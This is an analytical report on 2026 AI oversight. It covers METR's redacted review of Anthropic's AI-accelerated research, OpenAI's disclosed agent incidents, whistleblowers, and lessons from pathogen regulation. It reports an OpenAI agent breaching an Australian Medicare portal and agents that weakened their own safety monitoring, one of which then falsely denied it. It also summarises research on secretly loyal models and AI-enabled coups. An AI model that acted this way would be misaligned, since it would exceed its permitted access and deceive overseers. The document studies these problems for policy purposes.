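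According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the current pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be its most worrying finding, but readers have to take it on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own staff disagreed about some of them, so another team with the same files might have reached a different answer.

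Even so, the arrangement was better than what NIH had in Wuhan, because an independent group saw the evidence and readers know where Anthropic removed something. EcoHealth's letters to NIH had neither safeguard, and a government adviser had secretly helped edit them.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

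Anthropic's case for confidentiality is stronger than the usual one for protecting trade secrets. If METR is right, Anthropic has learned how to make AI research much faster, and publishing the details could help every rival do the same. People who fear rapid progress have particular reason to oppose that. Fewer companies might also invite evaluators if they could not protect their secrets. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report at all.

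These are good reasons not to publish, but weaker reasons to refuse a confidential reading. Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply the same day and asked for a private copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. Anthropic might fairly worry that a committee of politicians would leak the report or lack the expertise to judge it. It could instead show the full text to Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on model safety, and let the institute tell the committee whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

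British committees can formally demand papers, but they have little practical power over a company based in San Francisco. Congress has more power over such a company, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### The August risk report

METR had also read the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models. In the public version, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

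METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, which is less than two. But Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning, and readers would have reacted differently to "roughly two", the wording METR suggested. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

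The gap between the two versions does not show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead the public, since cautious people who doubted their own estimate could have written the same summary. The company also gave the private version to the people most likely to notice the difference and let them publish their criticism.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the models of the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no", which outsiders would have had little chance of catching without the reviewers' access to unpublished material. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all the work. Later in the year, METR found such a speed-up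 at Anthropic.

### Who decides that a threshold has been met

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a "voluntary framework". According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. It does not depend on a model or research programme passing a fixed test. Anthropic must therefore choose the earlier period, forecast its own progress and judge what caused it. METR's figure of 1.9 does not establish whether the threshold has been met, because its comparison period may not be the one the policy requires.

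In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

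A day earlier, the company had reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, because the company was assessing only Mythos 5.2 in the first, while in the filing it also counted the progress it expected from later models.

Anthropic used its discretion cautiously, since it could have waited for clearer results from existing models. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but the filing does not prove that. Anthropic also had a reason to be frank, because American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such a filing. The same discretion would have let a less cautious company say nothing. No outside body had to agree with the decision, and none could have made it for Anthropic. Anthropic can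 also rewrite the policy, and it issued three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

### When OpenAI told Australia

An outside evaluator can study slow trends over eleven weeks, but after an accident the people affected need to know quickly what happened, and the developer may be the only one who can tell them. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

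One of them involved a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached the portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

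The dates alone do not show that OpenAI knew about the breach for months before reporting it. A company running large numbers of agents may need time to find a breach in its records, and more time to identify whose system was involved. If OpenAI recognised the breach in June, it should have told the Australians then, even if it could not yet explain it. If it found out only in September, it notified them reasonably fast, but its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government health system for months. In either case, Australia could not protect the portal because it did not know there was a problem.

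The new American reporting deadlines might not have helped, because they start only when an event fits the legal definition, and the reports go to American officials. A foreign government would still depend on the company or those officials to tell it. A simpler rule would require a developer to promptly notify the owner of any system its agents enter without permission, and no one would have to decide whether the event was catastrophic.

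OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, since a company that said nothing would have looked safer. For the same reason, outsiders should not compare developers by counting disclosures. Nineteen published cases could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other developers' agents, or that OpenAI looks harder for misbehavior and discloses more of what it finds.

Developers can also have trouble learning what their own agents have done. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A company's public report can be no better than its own records, and an agent that misreports its actions makes those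 records less reliable.

### Employees who speak out

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The resignation drew wide attention, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken"; OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

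Robinson's departure is particularly informative because outsiders rely on those reports to judge OpenAI's models, and he was in a good position to know how the company produced them. But calling the culture broken is a judgement, and people who worked beside him could honestly disagree. OpenAI's answer is just as hard to check unless the company says what it slowed down, when and for how long.

Insiders can sometimes say such things without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. The public learned that a serving senior scientist takes the danger seriously, but not what evidence led him to his estimate.

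Whistleblower laws help most when an employee has evidence of a specific danger or broken rule and takes it to the authorities. They are much less useful to someone who thinks lawful work is reckless, because officials may have no power to act on the complaint. For example, an employee who believes Anthropic's thresholds are too lax cannot report a breach if the company has followed them. Anthropic has a policy that lets staff report violations of its scaling policy and protects those who do, but these reports also concern whether the company follows its own rules.

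Legal protection cannot help employees report what they don't know. If a company limits a sensitive project to a few people, hundreds of others can honestly say they have seen nothing wrong. Legal protection also doesn't remove every reason to stay quiet. Someone whose savings are mostly in company shares could lose a lot of money by causing a scandal, even if nobody retaliates.

On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose valuable staff and might feel pressure to change. But the public would lose people who could recognise a problem from the inside, and the knowledge of those who left would soon be out of date. METR's estimate implies that a researcher who spends a year away from Anthropic now misses about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

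### A delay that nobody ordered

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

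As an experiment in limiting internal deployment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

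Anthropic did give something up by delaying. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had taken the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down unless its rivals did, and that it would lose to them if it failed to automate its own research (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On that reading, Anthropic would not have taken even this small step unilaterally. The delay may also make it easier for Anthropic to ask Congress for a rule that binds everyone, which Amodei supports.

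However, no outsider can hold Anthropic to these promises. No regulator ordered the delay, and nobody could fine the company for ending it early unless the promise became part of the framework that California requires it to follow. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control of the company for a long time through a special class of share. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission.

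Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic was keeping its word. A large training run uses so much computing power that some employees and suppliers would notice when one started. Compliance with the 14-day rule is harder to observe because it depends on the purpose of the research. If engineers used a new model on its ninth day to find a fault in the training code, the company could call it safety work, and it might be right, even if the repair also made the next model more capable.

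METR staff might see a case where senior insiders run dual-use research at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six of them company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic chose to invite them, and it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

### If leaders need fewer people

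Most of these ways of learning about a company depend on its employees, who answer an evaluator's questions, notice a breach or resign in protest. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could weaken this check. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical experts, and some of them may refuse or warn the public. A leader whose AI systems could do those people's work would no longer need their cooperation.

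The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state or company could openly build AI systems that obey one person rather than the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their interests, and the hidden loyalty might spread as other organisations used the model or it helped build later models. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or breaking into computers.

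The argument matters for research oversight even if nobody is planning a coup. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider about it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ in a project of *n* people, or about 95% for 300 people, 26% for 30 and 5% for five. A research director who replaced most of a team with AI agents would leave far fewer people who might tell outsiders.

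Employees share a culture, a cover story and often a belief in the work, so they do not decide independently whether to expose it. Biopreparat's thousands of staff kept most of its secrets until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. The need for staff was therefore a much weaker check than a calculation that treats their decisions as independent would suggest. It still mattered, because the Soviet Union could not run the programme without people like Pasechnik, and any one of them could expose it.

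Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea that companies will need fewer people for the same work. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is a poor measure of useful work, and a company can use the extra output to do more research with the same staff. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, so Anthropic's leaders still need their researchers, but those researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

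Seizing power would take much more than automated research. A company's leaders have no army, and they depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers and customers who could cut them off. Competitors with similar models could help a government resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about a project that gets far ahead of the rest, or a head of state who already commands the army. Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that fewer people will know what a company is doing.

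AI agents might also make better witnesses than people. A company can record everything an agent does and search the records later, and it could train agents to refuse illegal orders or report them. But the company's leaders control both the records and the training. A human engineer can take what she knows to a regulator or a newspaper, while the company can delete or retrain an agent.

The three authors recommend rules against using AI to seize power, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most powerful systems for several parties who can check one another. The auditors would need to examine the model and its training records in detail. Anthropic has given outsiders roughly this kind of access, but its leaders chose to do so, and another company's leaders could refuse.

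## Does the record on pathogens show that AI cannot be controlled?

Some people who work on AI safety think governments are incapable of restraining AI companies, which would make the bills in Congress pointless. Their main evidence is gain-of-function research. They argue that governments could not stop a small, unprofitable field even after a pandemic, and so will not stop a rich industry.

### The argument from an easier case

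By spring 2022, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, were telling advocates of AI regulation to get gain-of-function research banned first. They argued that the attempt would be good practice, and that if it failed, the advocates would learn not to count on governments. That October, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, set out the argument more fully. Writing as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalled urging effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to treat biological risk as a "practice-run for AI".

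Soares calls the COVID-19 pandemic a warning shot, a disaster large enough to show governments a danger while they can still act. He thinks a ban on gain-of-function research should have been easy afterward, because the public funds many of the laboratories and, in his view, little supports the research except "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool". Yet campaigners had managed "approximately nothing", he wrote. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI disaster therefore has to explain why they would do better than they did in 2021.

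The argument does not depend on COVID-19 having come from a laboratory, since a natural pandemic also shows what a virus can do. But Fabian Schimpf replied to Soares that officials who blamed animals had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects people from natural viruses too. Another commenter, habryka, expected similar excuses after an AI accident, such as the claim that one company's chief executive was evil.

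Not everyone drew Soares's conclusion. Two months later, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider stopping anyone from building it, rather than only trying to build a safer one first. Trying to stop it can be worthwhile even if the attempt will probably fail. MIRI itself changed course. After the release of ChatGPT, it wrote that governments now seemed more likely to pass meaningful rules. By 2024 it was trying to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, which it called "the most viable path". MIRI may have thought the other paths were worse, but it evidently did not regard the failure on pathogens as decisive.

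### How much one failure proves

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said the only viable counterargument to Soares was that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought this left perhaps a 10% hope of sane government behaviour on AI, and he asked for examples.

A commenter, Mau, suggested nuclear weapons as an example of successful control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Many governments had much stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone has to want an enhanced flu virus. The success is partial, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. Another commenter, LawrenceC, noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could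 put pressure on their allies. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their own weapons for the time being. A similar bargain on AI might stop smaller countries from building frontier models, but MIRI wants the leading countries to stop as well, and non-proliferation is weak evidence that they would.

The attempt to restrain gain-of-function research was also weaker than the word "ban" implies. The 2014 measure only paused federal funding, and NIH, which paid for most of the research, decided what the pause covered. AI has no equivalent agency with decades of experience and a large grant programme to defend, although AI companies have even more money at stake.

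Some specialists did not want a simple ban either. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* includes a tentative recollection that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress. A contributor to *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* criticises the attitude "Biosecurity Is Simple, I Would Just Ban All GOF." If experts advised governments to do something else, the absence of a ban is weaker evidence of what governments are able to do.

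Few voters were asking for limits on gain-of-function research. According to The New Atlantis, the public hardly knew the term before COVID-19. Afterwards, nobody could establish whether a laboratory was to blame. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the reaction depends on blame, because people see a pandemic as a natural event, but if the media could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company, AI research would be nearly shut down.

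The history of pathogen rules gives this some support. Congress tightened the select agent rules within a year of the anthrax letters, much faster than it responded to COVID-19, which killed millions. The letters were plainly a crime, and the tighter rules applied to a few hundred laboratories. An AI accident might resemble either case, depending on how clearly investigators could trace the harm to a developer.

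Vaniver, replying to Soares's critics, insisted that failure at an easy task is still evidence about a hard one. Mau agreed, but thought the evidence much too weak to show that policy would probably fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in 2022 someone thought there was a 30% chance that governments could restrain AI. Suppose also that governments incapable of this would have failed on gain-of-function research about 95% of the time, and that capable ones might still have failed 60% of the time, because few voters cared and the experts disagreed. The failure should then lower the person's estimate from 30% to about 21%. To get below 5%, they would have to think that capable governments would have failed less than 12% of the time, which is hard to believe given how little pressure there was for a ban before 2022.

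A warning might also work without governments. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both told Soares that they mainly hoped it would change how AI companies behave. Two other commenters estimated how likely a warning was to help. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did, he gave an 80% chance that civilisation would respond with more safety work and caution, and a 70% chance that this response would be enough, which makes a 56% chance of success after a warning. elifland thought a warning was likely, at 75%, but gave campaigners only a 50% chance of having a good plan, a 35% chance of getting it adopted, and a 5% chance that it would turn disaster into success. Multiplied together, these give a 0.66% chance that a warning happens and leads to success.

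The two were answering slightly different questions, because elifland assumed disaster would follow without warning. But they disagreed mainly about how hard the technical problem is. Someone who thinks a few more years of safety research would probably solve it has good reason to want a capable government, even if all it can do is cause delay.

### What the 2026 ban changes

A government can overrule the defenders of gain-of-function research. With the suspensions of 2025 and the funding ban of July 2026, one eventually overruled many of its country's virologists and an agency that had defended the research for more than a decade. Soares could fairly say that the campaign against this research had achieved very little, but he wrote before these measures.

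The ban still falls well short of the global coordination Soares had in mind. It covers only one country's public money. It came more than six years after the pandemic began, and almost 15 years after the argument over the ferret experiments. Soares had also criticised governments for neglecting vaccine infrastructure, and in August 2025 the same administration wound down about $500 million worth of mRNA vaccine projects.

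Soares was sceptical that governments would improve as sensible advisers rose to senior posts. The ban came about instead when suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory and anger at NIH became a political cause, and a president who shared them signed an order that many experts thought too vague. NIH used the order to halt work on tuberculosis.

Public anger after an AI disaster might produce a similarly severe and badly aimed law. For example, Congress could restrict the chatbots that voters know but leave companies free to use stronger models internally. The pathogen record is therefore better evidence that governments act late and clumsily than that they never act. Late action would be little help, though, if the first serious AI accident left no chance to respond.

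### Six ways around a rule

The forum debate includes relatively little about how to make a ban work once it exists. In the cases below, work or information got past the people who were supposed to check it. Several cases involved no wrongdoing, and the AI parallels are mostly weaknesses in oversight rather than attempts to evade it.

| Route | Pathogen or weapons case | How firmly established | Closest AI parallel |
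|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | NIH decided that the funding pause did not cover the Wuhan hybrids | Documented; a judgement NIH was entitled to make, which critics dispute | Some lawyers say Europe's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models |
| Self-approval | Staff at the funding agency chose which proposals to refer for P3CO review | Documented and lawful | Anthropic decides whether it has met its own risk threshold |
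| Intermediary | NIH depended on EcoHealth to obtain information from Wuhan | Documented | A government could give secret work to a private company (hypothetical) |
| Missing records | NIH asked twice for the Wuhan notebooks and did not get them | Documented | An OpenAI agent falsely denied weakening safety monitoring |
| Trusted access | Bruce Ivins kept a flask of anthrax spores and could work alone at night | Access documented; the FBI concluded he was guilty, but no court tried him | OpenAI agents with routine tasks weakened its monitoring |
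| Withheld information | David Morens used private email to hide correspondence from records requests | Admitted in a guilty plea | Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, openly and by agreement |

Hardly any of this depends on biology. A software company can define a project narrowly or approve its own work, just as a vaccine maker can. One LessWrong user predicted that if a government banned artificial general intelligence, developers would call their work "tool AI", much as the Wuhan researchers had distinguished SARS-like viruses from SARS. So even if Soares was wrong about political will, his pessimism may be justified because a determined government could pass a law and still not find out when it applied.

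Some of these routes should be easier to close in AI. An AI company could store copies of its agents' records with an auditor, making the records less likely to go missing as the Wuhan notebooks did. A threshold based on computing power would also cover a project whatever its developer called it. Trusted access may be harder to deal with, because an AI company may give thousands of agents access to its code, while a laboratory has to watch a few dozen people with keys.

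### Where the comparison breaks down

*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that comparisons between the two have directly inspired policies, so it matters where they are misleading. Soares's claim that pathogens are the easier case is only partly right.

Pathogens are much harder to detect than the training of frontier AI models. A dangerous culture fits in one vial, whereas inspectors can find the data centres that train these models. Models become harder to track after training, because a thief could carry the weights away on a few disks and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

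AI also has only about five leading developers, while 276 organisations were registered to hold select agents in a recent count. But very few laboratories do the most dangerous pathogen work, and copying them does not get much cheaper each year. If Chinese models are as close behind as some estimates suggest, a rule that binds only the five leading developers will soon fail to cover others with equally capable models.

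Soares's strongest argument is about profit. A virologist who gives up an enhanced-virus project may lose a grant, but an AI company that stops training could lose its customers and investors. Profit also gives governments some leverage. A company with billions in sales has a lot to lose from a fine or exclusion from the European market, and it will want the regulator to catch competitors who cheat. However, it also has the money to lobby against the rules before they are adopted.

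Military value may matter even more. Kaj Sotala, in reply to Soares, recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples were human cloning, chemical weapons (which are not very effective in modern war) and ozone-damaging chemicals (which industry could replace). Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union wanted them and pursued them despite signing the treaty.

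Governments want AI. Jacob Cannell reminded Soares that the American government built nuclear weapons after the physicist Leo Szilard, with Albert Einstein's help, persuaded it to take them seriously. A government that believes the warnings about AI might likewise speed up its development. On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares's post, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. This was far bolder than anything it had done about gain-of-function research, and it showed that Washington would accept large costs over AI. But the aim was to stay ahead of China, and American companies could keep building AI.

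Pathogen policy has moved slowly even when officials were alarmed. Wolinetz, the former NIH policy official, told the Senate approvingly that past American biosecurity policies had each "involved years of development". If AI keeps improving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a rule that takes years to draft could be out of date before it takes effect. Officials could write rules that tighten automatically as models improve, but they would still need new tests for unforeseen abilities.

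### Licensing AI like anthrax

Most licensing systems apply when a company sells a product. The select agent programme also covers research, which is why Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examine it as a model for AI in *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They draw on published evidence and interviews with three former CDC officials. They conclude that the programme has probably made laboratories safer, and that it sets a useful precedent for requiring a licence before a company develops a high-risk model.

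The programme does sometimes block research. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked 10 registrations, when about 300 organisations were registered at a time. Scientists also need special permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors use against it. Between January 2014 and December 2021 they made 113 requests. Officials found that 20 fell under the rule and refused eight because the results could have made a human disease harder to control.

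A refusal rate of 40% is impressive and contrasts sharply with P3CO, which examined only a handful of proposals. But the figures do not measure how many accidents or attacks the programme prevented, and they leave out anyone who failed to ask for approval. All three interviewees had worked for the regulator, so they may have been inclined to think well of it, but they also criticised it. One, now a senior official at a high-containment laboratory, said a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. In an earlier survey, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades.

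Anderson-Samways and Acharya find the programme's list a poor guide to new dangers. Even specialists may disagree about an engineered virus's properties until they test it, and a newly trained AI model is similar. *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a later RAND study (Williams, Popescu and Berke, 2025), also focuses on what the programme misses.

Canada has a better approach to unfamiliar risks. It keeps a list of the most sensitive agents, but they account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work it regulates. Laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens in general, and those doing research must submit a plan for controlling the risks, including the risk that someone misuses the results. An AI regulator could similarly set fixed security rules for every model above a certain size and require a risk assessment for each one. Canadian laboratories write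 their own plans, so a regulator taking this approach would need a way to check them.

Checking would require experts. The IAPS study found that the programme's inspectors generally had the necessary scientific training but needed more to keep up with new research. AI specialists would be harder to recruit because companies pay them so much. Inspectors may also avoid using their own judgement. One interviewee said that CDC officials feared blame for assessing a risk wrongly, whereas with a checklist they could say that the laboratory should have followed it. Checklists are also a problem in AI because a company that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping the tests secret and changing them often. They also suggest that slowing or pausing development may be necessary where nobody can assess the risk reliably.

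A licence also wouldn't stop an approved insider like Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. The AI equivalent would be a research director at a licensed company who misused a model that inspectors had already passed.

### Whether a secret AI project would leak

If inspectors miss a project, someone inside might still expose it. In 2016 David Robert Grimes, a physicist, published a model of how long secrets last, in a paper called *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come out long ago. In simplified form, the chance that a secret has leaked is

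P = 1 − exp(−Nφt)

where *N* is the number of people who know it, *t* is the number of years they have kept it, and φ is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated φ from three secrets that came out. His lowest estimate came from the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people could have exposed it, that it had lasted about six years, and that such a secret had a 50% chance of coming out by then. These assumptions give a φ of about 4.1 in a million.

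Biopreparat, the Soviet front for biological weapons, had by some estimates about 30,000 employees and operated for roughly 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Multiplying 30,000 by 16 years and by 4.09 in a million gives 1.96, which corresponds to an 86% chance of exposure under the simplified formula and 84% under Grimes's unsimplified one. For an AI project with 100 people over five years, the chance is only 0.2%.

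These results are less precise than they look. Most of Biopreparat's employees did not know its full purpose. If only 3,000 knew, the chance of exposure over 16 years falls from 86% to 18%. The choice of φ matters even more. Another of Grimes's cases, faulty forensic work at the FBI, involved about 500 people and gives a φ 60 times higher. With that value, the AI project's chance of exposure rises from 0.2% to about 12%.

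Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, so people may be better at keeping secrets than his figures imply. He also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that the chance stays the same from year to year. But an engineer who thinks a project could kill millions of people may be far more willing to talk than someone who merely finds it improper, and a single arrest could frighten everyone else into silence.

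A leak can fall short of proof. Western governments suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk for years but could not prove it. Snowden was persuasive because he took documents with him. An AI researcher who left with only a personal account might achieve no more than the employees who resigned in 2026.

Outsiders can also discover a secret without an insider's help, for instance by noticing a data centre's electricity use, and official inquiries can uncover one. The model does not account for either possibility. At least three CIA employees knew in 1970 that they had kept the shellfish toxin. For three people over five years, the formula gives about one chance in 16,000 that the secret would come out. But it came out after the CIA's directors had told staff to report past misconduct. In a small AI project, where a spontaneous leak is unlikely, a direct question from someone with the power to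 demand an answer may be more likely to expose a secret.
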